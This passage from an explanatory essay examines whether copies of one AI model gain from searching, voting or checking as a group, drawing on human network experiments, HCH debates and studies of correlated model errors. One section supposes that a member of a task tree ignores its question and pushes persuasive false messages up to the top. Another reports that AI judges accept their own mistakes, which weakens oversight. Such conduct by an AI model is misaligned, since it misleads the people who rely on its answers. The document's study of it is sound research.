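When copies propose ways to split a question, their moves are more like those in Wildcat Wells, because a copy can discard a plan and write a completely different one. But if copies tend to edit someone else's plan after reading it instead of starting again, the statistical problem is the better comparison.

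### Pairs that work apart and then meet

Derex and Boyd used a task whose best solutions combine discoveries from two separate lines of work. In Montpellier, 144 students in groups of six tried to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by mixing three ingredients at a time. Everyone began with the same six ingredients, which allow 56 mixtures if an ingredient can be used more than once. There were two hidden types of ingredient, each with three ingredients worth 6, 8 and 10. A mixture of all three ingredients of one type scored twice their sum, or 48, while mixing types halved the score, so the starting problem had two equally good peaks.

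Reaching one peak unlocked a new ingredient called A1, and reaching the other unlocked B1. Mixtures with A1 could lead to A2 and then A3, and mixtures with B1 could lead to B2 and then B3. A player needed both A3 and B3 to get further.

Twelve groups were fully connected, so all six members saw everyone's mixtures after each of 72 trials. Each of the other twelve groups was split into three pairs, which had no contact with each other for the first 36 trials. Members then took turns visiting another pair for three trials before returning to their own.

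| | Fully connected groups (12) | Groups of three pairs (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Found A3 | 6 | 11 |
| Found B3 | 4 | 8 |
| Found both | 0 | 7 |

All seven groups that found both went on to combine them. The fully connected groups were ahead at first, but on average they produced their best remedy after only 35 trials. Once a group made progress along one path, its refined mixtures scored so much better than early mixtures on the other path that nobody had a reason to switch.

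Separation helped only if the pairs took different paths. In three of the five groups of pairs that did not find both ingredients, all three pairs had taken the same path. That is about the number expected by chance. If each pair is equally likely to take either path, all three take the same one with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4, or in three groups out of twelve.

Copies of one model could do much worse. If each pair of copies had a 90 per cent chance of taking path A, all three pairs would take the same path 73 per cent of the time, and keeping them apart would help little. The students may also have had a slight shared preference. Derex and Boyd suggest that more groups found A3 because people tended to put warm-coloured ingredients together.

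The students' result is harder to apply to copies than the data scientists' result, because the students all started with the same ingredients and instructions and the variety came from their own guesses. A designer could assign each branch of a task tree its own path only after learning that both paths exist.

### Contact with breaks

Breaks can also be short and regular. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, gave groups of three travelling salesperson problems, which meant finding the shortest round trip through 25 cities. Each person had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds to improve their route. In some groups, members saw each other's latest routes every round. In others, they saw them every third round or never.

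| Contact | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried | Groups that found the shortest route when the software saved each person's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

The groups with breaks got most of the benefits of both constant contact and no contact. They found the shortest route more often than the groups with constant contact, and the difference was statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for ability and other factors. They did not find it significantly more often than the groups with no contact. Their average route was about as good as with constant contact and clearly better than with no contact.

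People with the best route in their group also improved most in rounds with contact, even though everyone else's route was worse. A worse route may contain correct stretches that the best one lacks, and the other routes contained more of these stretches after a break. So the people with the best routes were using parts of other people's solutions, as the agents in the simulation by Akçakır and colleagues did when they collaborated.

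In a second set of trials, the software saved each person's best route and let them reload it with one click. People then tried 20 to 29 per cent fewer different routes, and the advantage of breaks disappeared. Bernstein and colleagues compare saving to constant contact, because both raise average quality and reduce exploration. A copy that can read its own best earlier answer is in a similar position to a person with a saved route. If copies respond as people did, a designer who separates them to keep their work varied may also need to hide each copy's earlier answers from it for a while.

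The groups with no contact show roughly how much independent effort helped. If three people have equal and independent chances of success, and at least one succeeds 44.1 per cent of the time, each person's chance is about 18 per cent. If three copies of a model had that same chance but always made identical moves, the chance that at least one succeeded would stay at 18 per cent, however many rounds they spent apart. The 18 per cent figure is approximate because the calculation treats the five maps as equally difficult, which they were not.

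### What the researchers controlled

Random assignment, or having the same people play on every network, makes the comparison between networks fair. But in all four experiments, the members of each group still differed from one another in ways the researchers did not set, on both the fast and the slow networks.

| Experiment | Held equal or measured | Left to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Mason and Watts | Group size and number of neighbours; each group played on all eight networks | Opening picks, search habits, willingness to copy |
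| Brackbill and Centola | The problem and the set of starting models in each pair of groups | Statistical skill, hunches about which variable to change |
| Derex and Boyd | Ingredients, number of trials, sex of the group's members | First guesses, colour preferences, methods |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Ability, through nine practice problems | Opening routes, methods |

Bernstein and colleagues came closest to measuring a difference between members. In their statistical model, groups that took breaks from contact scored 0.285 higher on a logarithmic scale of route quality than groups in constant contact, and groups scored 0.068 higher for each additional practice problem their best member had solved. Constant contact was therefore about as harmful as having a best member who had solved four fewer practice problems. But the practice scores measure how good people were, not whether they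 worked in different ways, since two people with the same score may make the same mistakes or completely different ones.

Each experiment estimates how much a slower network improves the performance of ordinary recruits on one task. For copies of one model, the relevant quantity is the improvement when group members barely differ. Researchers cannot recruit sixteen identical people, but they could compare groups of very similar people with groups of very different ones, on both fast and slow networks. None of the four teams did this. Their results show that communication can destroy useful variety, but not how much of that variety came from the members being different people.

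### People who each do a small part

In all four experiments, every member of a group worked on the whole problem. Ought came closer to a task tree by testing whether people could solve programming puzzles by taking short turns. The first person received a puzzle from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems, and recorded their thoughts in a shared document. After a few minutes, the next person took over the document, and so on. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, who heard about the experiment from a participant, remembered the turns as about five minutes long. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had assumed ten minutes in a prediction he wrote before the experiment began.

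According to the participant, people spent their turns catching up, repeated each other's work and made little cumulative progress. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the document and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn.

Shah had expected something like this. Shah predicted that splitting the work on one hard puzzle would make it more than 50 times slower, requiring over 250 hours of work from 1,500 people. On an easier puzzle, Shah thought the fifth person might ignore the first four and find the answer. Shah would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns, and guessed that Ought had chosen difficult conditions to find out where factored cognition would fail.

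The workers were different people, which matters more here than in the network experiments. If one unusually good programmer solved most of the puzzles, a line of copies of that programmer would often have finished in the first turn, while a line of copies of someone else might never have finished. Copies might understand each other's notes more easily, although Shah thought that explaining a solution would be hard even between two copies of the same person if only one knew the answer.

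The experiment also tested a chain rather than a tree, because each person inherited an unfinished job instead of a separate subquestion. The failure shows how hard it is to hand over context, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a parent writes good subquestions.

Groups of people can split some problems successfully. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* covers 1,140 group discussions in online chatrooms. Groups told to break an estimate into simpler parts did better than groups told to combine their first guesses. For instance, to estimate the number of bus journeys in a city, a group could first estimate the population, the share of people who take the bus and how many trips each rider makes. Splitting also helped more when groups did it together than when individuals did it alone. This is encouraging for factored cognition, but workers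 at the bottom of a task tree, unlike members of a chat, usually can't correct a bad split as they go.

### Do the failures of organisations carry over to HCH?

Wentworth cited Ought's results in a 2022 post arguing that HCH would fail for the same reasons that human organisations do. The post was deliberately one-sided, and Wentworth said it expressed intuitions rather than a considered judgement. Its main claim was that people who have worked in companies already know that humans are bad at dividing up intellectual work. Wentworth argued that most bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help, so replacing them with more helpful ones would not solve the problem. In Wentworth's view, organisations lack both people who can coordinate the work and good ways of passing information between its parts.

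One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who asks a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs, and the lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects the contract to be worse than one written by an owner who is also a legal expert, even though the owner and the lawyer are both competent and want the same thing. Another participant in the discussion described a similar problem in engineering teams. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, and an engineer will see this only if they understand both parts of the project. In a task tree, those parts would probably go to different siblings.

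Others pointed out that large companies achieve things that individuals can't. Wentworth agreed that some problems can be split, and gave assembly lines as an example. But a hundred people can also succeed because one of them does most of the thinking, which a task tree does not allow. Wentworth asked whether solving the alignment problem would involve even one subproblem that people cannot split without missing something crucial. This is a demanding standard, since one such subproblem would make the tree fail, however well it handled the others.

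#### Shared interests and free labour

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, replied that HCH differs from an organisation in two important ways. Its members are copies, so they have the same interests, and it has unlimited free labour. Economic theories of why firms exist and why markets are inefficient assume that people want different things. Dai argued that most of the inefficiencies in those theories would disappear without that assumption. Dai was also sceptical of HCH overall, but mainly objected that Wentworth had not explained why HCH would have the problems of organisations despite these differences.

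Wentworth answered that shared interests do not solve credit assignment, which means working out which contributions helped and which did harm. Economists usually treat this as a problem of incentives, but it is also one of information. Even if every member of a tree is honest, someone has to find out which of perhaps thousands of subanswers caused a wrong answer. Prices are useful for a similar reason, because people can learn from them how much others value something.

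Another participant offered an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates had spent hours every week negotiating rules about visits and takeaway food. They then agreed that each person would estimate the infection risk of their own activities and pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching covid. The negotiations became much shorter. The housemates had trusted each other from the start, but had lacked a quick way to compare the costs and benefits of each other's plans.

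Dai accepted that this kind of information matters, but pointed out that gathering it just takes work, and labour is not scarce in HCH. Dai saw conflicting interests as a different problem, because they give people a reason to distort the information. Dai also asked how anyone could learn from organisations what would happen without the incentive to claim credit, since people in nearly every organisation have some such incentive. Wentworth replied that small start-ups come close to lacking it. Those where Wentworth had worked had about 20 people, who were mostly not competing for credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems.

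This seems to me the weakest point in each position. Start-ups are better evidence than large bureaucracies, but their members still differ in knowledge and skill, so they cannot show how copies would coordinate. Free labour, on the other hand, exists only in the idealised version of HCH. In a real task tree, checking thousands of subanswers uses up part of the budget.

Shah raised another difference, which Wentworth accepted. Teaching a procedure to a human organisation takes more effort the more people the organisation has, but a good procedure developed for one model can be used for every copy, so the same effort allows a much more sophisticated procedure. Wentworth thought that if this was what would make HCH work, its supporters should say so more clearly and start testing such procedures on people.

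#### Persuasive but false messages

Wentworth also argued that a large tree would select for persuasive messages, whatever its members intended. A member far down the tree might ignore its question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is convincing, the member above passes it on, and so does the next member up. Accurate messages have an advantage only if they are also more convincing. A bigger tree has more competing messages, so the ones that reach the top are likely to be more persuasive.

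A simple calculation shows when size makes this worse. Suppose every member has b children, a fraction e of members produce a misleading message, and each message has a probability r of getting past each member above it. There are bᵈ members at depth d, so the expected number of their messages that get through is:

e × bᵈ × rᵈ = e × (br)ᵈ

If br is above 1, each extra level adds more misleading messages than the one before. With ten children per member, this happens when the average message has more than a 10 per cent chance of being passed on. Below that, deep levels add very few misleading messages.

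The calculation gives the expected number if every message has the same chance at every step. Copies may not behave like this, because an argument that fools one copy is likely to fool another. Suppose one false message in 20 convinces any given reader. If three readers judge independently, only 1 false message in 8,000 gets past all of them. If the same messages convince every copy, 1 in 20 gets past all three, and adding more levels of copies filters out nothing more. Copies usually read a message in different contexts, so the real figure should lie between the two. Copies with the same interests have no motive to mislead each other, but an honest mistake may be harder to catch because they also share weights.

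Wentworth was less certain about this danger than about the others, and thought copies who knew about it might be able to guard against it. Wentworth was also more optimistic about a version of HCH whose members could run experiments. A failed experiment can expose a false claim that every copy finds convincing.

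## How alike the answers of copies are

If one copy believes a false message or gets a question wrong, other copies are likely to do the same. The more often this happens, the less a designer gains by asking more copies. Error correlation measures this tendency, and is 0 if the copies' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistakes.

### What correlated members are worth

Imagine that n members each estimate the cost of a transit system, and someone averages the estimates. If each member's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation r, the error of the average has variance:

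σ² × (r + (1 − r) / n)

The term (1 − r) / n shrinks as the group grows, because individual errors cancel out. The term r does not shrink, because all the members share that part of the error. With independent errors the variance would be σ² / n, so n correlated members do as well as this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Sixteen members are equivalent to 6.4 independent ones if the correlation r is 0.1, and to 1.9 if r is 0.5. However many members join, the effective number can't exceed 1/r, which is 10 when r is 0.1 and 2 when r is 0.5.

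The formula assumes that all members are equally accurate, every pair is equally correlated, and each estimate counts equally in the average. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same result for the share of members who answer a question correctly. In both cases, the formula describes only how much errors vary. If every member tends to guess 20 per cent too high, the average will also be about 20 per cent too high, however large the group is.

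### Independent draws from one model

Because r measures whether members go wrong on the same questions, it can be above 0 even when copies work separately and make independent random draws. All the copies draw from the same probabilities, so if the model gives one particular wrong answer to a question 60 per cent of the time, every copy has a 60 per cent chance of giving it.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured both kinds of dependence in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They gave 15 open-weight models 529 Fermi problems, which require rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Groups of up to 30 copies answered without contact, and the researchers averaged their answers on a logarithmic scale, so that an answer ten times too high could cancel one ten times too low.

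After the researchers subtracted the model's average error on a question in a given run, the remaining errors of two copies in that run were nearly independent, with a correlation between −0.010 and 0.032. When they subtracted only the average over all runs, the correlation was as high as 0.65 for one model, because some runs used a different prompt, which shifted all their copies' answers together. Across the whole set of questions, the errors of two copies had a correlation of 0.906, which makes thirty copies worth 1.1 independent ones.

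Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by only 1.7 per cent for the median model and 5.4 per cent at most. If each model's answers to a question had been too high as often as too low, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this pattern accounted for only about 17 per cent of the shared error. Most of the rest was specific to individual questions.

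The correlation also depends on the test. It was 0.763 on 15 questions about how many objects were in a container. On those questions, averaging thirty answers from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of the model that played Wildcat Wells, reduced its error by 21.7 per cent. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters and ran with extended reasoning switched off, so copies of a frontier model may give less similar answers.

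### Votes and reliable checkers

Designers can't average yes-or-no answers, so they usually take a majority vote. Consider a model that answers half of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the other half only 40 per cent of the time. One copy is right on 65 per cent of the questions. If a single copy has a chance p of being right, a vote of three has a chance of:

3p² − 2p³

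This raises 90 per cent to 97.2 and lowers 40 per cent to 35.2, so the overall figure is 66.2 per cent. Bigger votes do worse because accuracy on the easier questions has little room to rise, while accuracy on the harder ones keeps falling. A very large vote gets all the easier questions right and none of the harder ones.

If someone can reliably recognise a correct answer, however, one is enough, and the chance that n copies produce at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

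| Copies | Majority vote | Reliable checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 66.2% | 89.2% |
| 5 | 65.4% | 96.1% |
| 15 | 60.7% | over 99.9% |
| Very many | 50% | 100% |

*Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the error rate of a majority vote approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

The effective number does not show this. In the example, the correlation between two copies' results is about 0.27, so a very large group is equivalent to about 3.6 independent voters. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates the accuracy of a vote from its effective number. Here the approximation gives about 73 per cent, while the true figure is 50 per cent. It assumes that the share of correct votes follows a bell curve, but in this example the share clusters around 90 per cent on some questions and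 40 per cent on others.

If a question has many possible answers, the correct one may win with only 40 per cent of the votes if the wrong answers are scattered. The result then depends on whether the model gives the correct answer more often than any other. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested this in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* with 13 open-weight models of up to 20 billion parameters.

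| Test | One copy correct | At least one of 30 correct | Change in vote accuracy from 2 to 30 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 34.3% | 54.4% | +0.3 points |
| GSM-Hard (the same with larger numbers) | 18.0% | 28.9% | +1.0 points |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 29.7% | 47.1% | +1.3 points |
| MMLU-Hard (general knowledge) | 52.4% | 67.7% | +0.8 points |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 83.1% | 88.4% | +0.8 points |

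At least one copy often gave the correct answer, but the vote rarely selected it. The correlation between one copy being right and another being right averaged 0.78. The researchers could predict a vote's accuracy to within half a point, on average, just from how often the model gave each answer.

These scores are low partly because the prompts asked for the answer before any explanation. Two of the models reasoned first anyway, and voting among thirty copies instead of using one raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points, while the accuracy of the other models changed by between −1.0 and +1.0 points. Copies that reason first can reach different answers by different routes, and the correlation for these two models was lower, at 0.66. Frontier models also reason before they answer, so voting probably helps them more than the table suggests. But reasoning does not remove shared mistakes. *Model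 Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, reports that a model given the same prompt repeats its systematic errors whatever the random seed.

### Repeated answers and checks in a task tree

The simplest way to use extra copies in a task tree is to have several answer each leaf, a piece that nobody splits further. In the earlier example of ten pieces and copies that are right 95 per cent of the time, a majority vote among three copies on each piece raised the chance of getting all ten right from about 60 per cent to 93 per cent, assuming that failures were independent.

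A more realistic assumption is that all copies fail on the same 4 per cent of the pieces and that their other failures are random. The vote then raises the figure only to about 66 per cent, and larger votes hardly improve on that. Under this assumption, the correlation is 0.79, almost the same as the average that Fortuna and Bertalanič measured.

A shared misreading is harder to notice than a wrong calculation. If a parent asks three children what a transit system will cost each year, all three may leave out the cost of building it. The parent would probably have read the question the same way, so when their answers agree, it has no reason to look further. According to *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement among runs of one model can be a better guide to how confident to be than agreement among different models, even though the single model's answers are less accurate. A parent can therefore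 learn something from disagreement among its children, but should not treat three matching answers as three separate pieces of evidence.

The parent could also check each answer itself. This helps only if the parent can find mistakes that the child missed, and several studies have found that models too often accept their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked answers to questions about medical images, and all six were more likely to accept a wrong answer of their own than one from another model. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports a similar bias towards a model's own solutions and those of related models. The more closely a checker's answers resembled the solver's in general, the more of the solver's mistakes it accepted.

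The pattern has exceptions. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models check advanced mathematics step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble finding errors in its own work, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's work, and did better on its own. All the checkers spotted a weaker model's errors more easily, so the difficulty depends partly on how subtle a mistake is, not just on which model made it.

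A check that does not depend on a model's judgement, such as running a program's tests or passing a proof to a formal proof checker, avoids the shared blind spot and comes closer to the reliable checker in the example. Many subquestions have no such check. For example, no program can test whether a plan for assessing a transit system omits something important.

### Reliability amplification

In 2016 Christiano considered how to stop failures from accumulating with every round of amplification. He used the term "reliability amplification" for turning an agent that usually works into one that fails much less often.

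In the proposed method, three agents discuss a decision and each suggests an action. Each agent then approves as many of the three suggestions as it likes, and the group picks at random among those with the most approvals. If each agent has an independent probability ε of being bad, the probability that at least two of the three are bad is:

3ε² − 2ε³

When ε is 1 per cent, this is about 0.03 per cent. One bad agent among three is less dangerous, as long as the two good ones can recognise each other's good suggestions.

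The calculation treats failure as depending on the agent, not the question. With probability 1 − ε, a draw produces an agent that behaves well on every input, and otherwise it produces one that may be actively hostile. Another draw is then a fresh chance to get a good agent. Christiano treated agents that usually behave well but fail on certain inputs as a separate problem, called security amplification. Comments on the post show why the distinction matters. One reader said that combining three identical agents is not useful, and another that the method would make failure more likely on any question that an agent usually gets wrong. This happens with the 40 per cent questions in the voting example.

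It is reasonable to treat random slips by copies with the same weights as independent, but not errors caused by flaws that training left in the weights. Every copy has those flaws, so running three copies does not give three chances to avoid them.

Christiano also named the condition that the agents have roughly equal abilities, because a bad agent much cleverer than the others could mislead them. They also need a way to agree when a question has several good answers. If an agent picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, and the good agents cannot tell which answers are good, the group will fail 1 per cent of the time. Copies have an advantage on both conditions, since their abilities are equal and their answers tend to coincide, but their wrong answers tend to coincide too.

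### How similar open-ended answers are

Error correlation is of little use for comparing proposals for splitting a question, since a question can have many good splits. For tasks like this, researchers usually compare the models' texts. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto for a social media page. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored the similarity of each pair. A score of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

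When one model answered the same request several times, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. For comparison, answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a language and a format. Using answers from the original study, they found that pairs expressing different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. An answer comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief could therefore score as near-duplicates.

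The objection weakens the original finding but does not overturn it. In new data from 15 models, the average similarity between answers from the same model was again about 0.8. The pairs of answers in the original study also exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. It is unknown whether people's answers would vary more. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with human writers, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

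They also counted ideas directly, which is more useful for judging how varied a set of proposals would be. Of 750 metaphors for time, 80.5 per cent used a river. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics. Over all twelve, the most common idea accounted for 48 per cent of the answers they could classify, and the answers were about as varied as if they had been split evenly among 3.3 ideas.

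If proposals for splitting a question were distributed like this, about half of a group of sixteen would start with the same plan, and the rest would be split among a few others. A slow network would have some variety to preserve, but far less than in simulations that start with random strings. The figures pool answers from 15 models, and answers from a single model may be more alike.

In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) calculated their own effective number from similarity scores. Copies of one model answering science questions had an effective number of about 1.2, and adding copies beyond about the fourth brought little benefit. They tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their measure probably also understates variety, for the reason Schaeffer and colleagues give. If every pair among sixteen answers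 had a similarity of 0.7, the measure would be only about 3.9, even if all sixteen expressed different ideas.

### Different models also share mistakes

Shared weights can't be the only reason copies fail together, because different models' mistakes are also correlated, though less strongly. On the Fermi problems, the errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.591, compared with 0.906 for two copies.

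*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. For 71 models on one public leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if the models had guessed randomly among the wrong options. For 349 models on another leaderboard, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies.

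Accuracy complicates such comparisons, because two good models agree often simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA to correct for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would both be right on 81 per cent of questions by chance. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that make different mistakes count as different. By this measure, too, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

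Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for accuracy. Using a different model as the checking parent in a task tree will therefore help most if the two models make different mistakes. Choosing a model from another company does not guarantee this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies, and 0.40 between judges from Google's Gemini family.

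Panels of AI judges provide some of the clearest measurements. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The panel's majority was right on 72 per cent of 1,000 items, whereas a majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94 per cent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9 per cent of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports similar results for 21 judges that labelled products for online shops. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

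| Members | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of one model, Fermi problems | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 30 answers from different models, Fermi problems | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| 9 judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 judges from several families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The rows come from different tasks, so only the two for Fermi problems directly compare copies with different models. All the figures describe members that had not seen each other's answers, and discussion tends to make answers more alike.

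Some of the correlation arises because certain questions are hard for everyone. Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed, and found that it explained only 6.8 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges. By the same formula, the annotators had an effective number of 5.8, compared with 2.2 for the models. That comparison is biased in the annotators' favour, because the correct answer was defined as whatever most of them had chosen.

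*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions about future events. It cites earlier work that put the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, but they answered different questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

In a group of different models, at least one is often right even when the majority vote is wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A checker that reliably identified correct answers would have improved accuracy far more than additional voters.

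### Post-training and the loss of variety

A base model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers then train it to follow instructions and solve problems, and this post-training removes much of the variety in its answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracks this loss of variety through three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewards it for correct answers to problems that a program can check.

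The study compares two versions of one model, called Think and Instruct, on 15 tasks. After supervised fine-tuning, the Think version had lost 62 per cent of the base model's variety and the Instruct version had lost 38 per cent. DPO then removed more variety from the Instruct version, which had more left. The Think version's training examples came from only two other models, and their uniformity may explain its large early loss. If so, the choice of training examples affects variety as well as the training method does.

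Some loss of variety is a sign of success, because a model that has learned to solve a problem stops giving assorted wrong answers to it. After fine-tuning, the Think version kept only 36 per cent of the original variety on school mathematics, where it was right 92 per cent of the time. On geometry problems, where it was right half the time, it kept 54 per cent. The loss on geometry is worse for copies, because it makes their answers more alike than before on problems they often get wrong.

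These percentages measure differences in wording and meaning, not the number of separate ideas. The study found that post-trained models still made logically distinct claims, so two copies may reach different conclusions in very similar prose.

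## Copies of one model searching on a network

If copies of one model tend to give the same answer, they may also start a search in the same place, and then even a network that spreads information slowly has no variety to preserve. He and colleagues collected 7,680 first picks in Wildcat Wells from groups of sixteen copies of gpt-oss-120b, and 7,677 of those picks were the exact centre of the map.

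### Everyone starts in the middle

The picks came from 480 games, one for each combination of eight networks and 60 maps, with 20 maps at each of three levels of difficulty. Each copy was told that it was one node in a network, that it could use its neighbours' results, and that its only aim was to maximise its own total over the fifteen rounds. The model kept no memory between rounds, so every prompt repeated the rules and listed all the results available to that copy.

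A player searching alone loses nothing by starting in the centre. He and colleagues placed the best peak at random, and the centre is closer on average to the rest of the map than any other cell is. For a group of sixteen, it wastes fifteen picks. On the hardest maps, about 5 per cent of cells are worth 80 or more. If sixteen players pick at random, the chance that at least one of them finds such a cell in the first round is:

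1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56 per cent

If they all pick the same typical cell, the chance is 5 per cent. On the easiest maps, where about a fifth of cells are worth 80 or more, the two figures are 97 and 20 per cent.

Only three opening picks were in any other cell, so all sixteen copies opened in the same cell in at least 477 of the 480 games. In those games, the copies learned nothing from their neighbours before the second round, whichever network they were on.

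He and colleagues suspect that the model doesn't work out where the other players are likely to begin, though they note that a habit of choosing midpoints would produce the same picks. Reasoning more about the other players might not have been enough, because copies that reason identically still need chance or their labels to end up in different cells. The copies could have used their number labels to divide up the map, but there is no sign of this in their picks. He and colleagues tested only this model, with one prompt template and one setting for how long it reasons, so another model might behave differently.

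### One extra sentence

In a second set of 480 games on the same maps, the researchers added a sentence to the first-round prompt that told each copy to "choose your guess uniformly at random from the grid". The prompts for later rounds stayed the same. The average payoff per pick rose by 9.44 points, and the copies with the standard prompt were still 6.53 points behind in the last round. They found a cell worth at least 99 in 25 to 54 per cent of games, depending on map difficulty, compared with 62 to 76 per cent for the copies that started at random.

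Two statistical programs also played the same maps. Both estimate the payoffs of untried cells from the cells that a player and its neighbours have already tried. Expected improvement (EI) picks the cell with the largest expected gain over the best payoff so far. Upper confidence bound (UCB) adds a bonus for uncertainty to each cell's estimated payoff and picks the cell with the highest total. Both programs started at random cells and found a payoff of at least 99 in 91 to 99 per cent of games. By the fifth round, they had already found such a payoff more often than either group of copies had by the fifteenth. The copies therefore had enough information to search much better than they did, although these programs suit smooth numerical maps and would not help split a question.

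To measure the effect of the network, He and colleagues fitted a straight line:

average payoff = level for the map's difficulty + β × ℓ

Here ℓ is the average path length, and a negative β means groups earn less on slower networks. The fit for people used 232 archived games from Mason and Watts's experiment and left out the difficulty term.

| Players | β | p-value | Picks close to a neighbour's last pick | Correlation between copying and payoff |
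|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, standard prompt | −0.41 | 0.62 | 77% | 0.25 |
| Copies, random first pick | −1.37 | 0.003 | 86% | 0.42 |
| EI program | −1.26 | 0.005 | 75% | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| UCB program | −0.99 | 0.026 | 74% | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| People | −4.65 | 0.010 | 54% | 0.69 |

Faster networks led to higher payoffs for the copies that started at random, as they did for people. The fastest and slowest networks differ by 1.67 steps, so using the fastest instead of the slowest raised these copies' payoffs by about 2.3 points. The added sentence raised them by about four times as much. The slope for people is larger, but they played on different maps, so only the directions of the slopes can be compared.

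Whether the sentence restored a missing network effect is less certain. With the standard prompt, the standard error of β is 0.82, so the data fit anything from about −2.0 to 1.2, including −1.37. The two slopes differ by 0.96, only about one standard error of the difference if the two sets of games are treated as independent. When He and colleagues first averaged the games played on the same network at the same difficulty, which removes most of the noise from individual maps, the standard errors fell to 0.35 and 0.39. The difference is then about 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive but below the usual threshold. There is good reason to expect a difference, because neighbours who have all tried the same cell have nothing useful to pass on. But the experiment gives much stronger evidence that a shared start lowers payoffs than that it makes the network irrelevant.

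### Fast copying and a narrow search

The copies also bunched together faster than people did. He and colleagues counted a pick as copying if it was within three cells of any neighbour's pick from the previous round. The copies did this in 77 or 86 per cent of rounds, compared with 54 per cent for people and less than 1 per cent for players who picked at random.

In games between people, the average distance between two players' picks fell from 43 cells in the first round to 10 in the last. For the copies that started at random and for the two programs, it started between 42 and 54 cells and fell to 2 or 3. The copies with the standard prompt made picks that were very close together from the start, and they ended about as close together as the rest. Who can see whom matters little once everyone is in the same small area.

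Bunching together isn't a failure in itself, since the programs also did it, usually on the best peak. The copies more often settled somewhere worse, and how much a copy imitated its neighbours was only weakly related to how much it earned. He et al. interpret this as the copies imitating where their neighbours are, with little regard to what those neighbours earn there.

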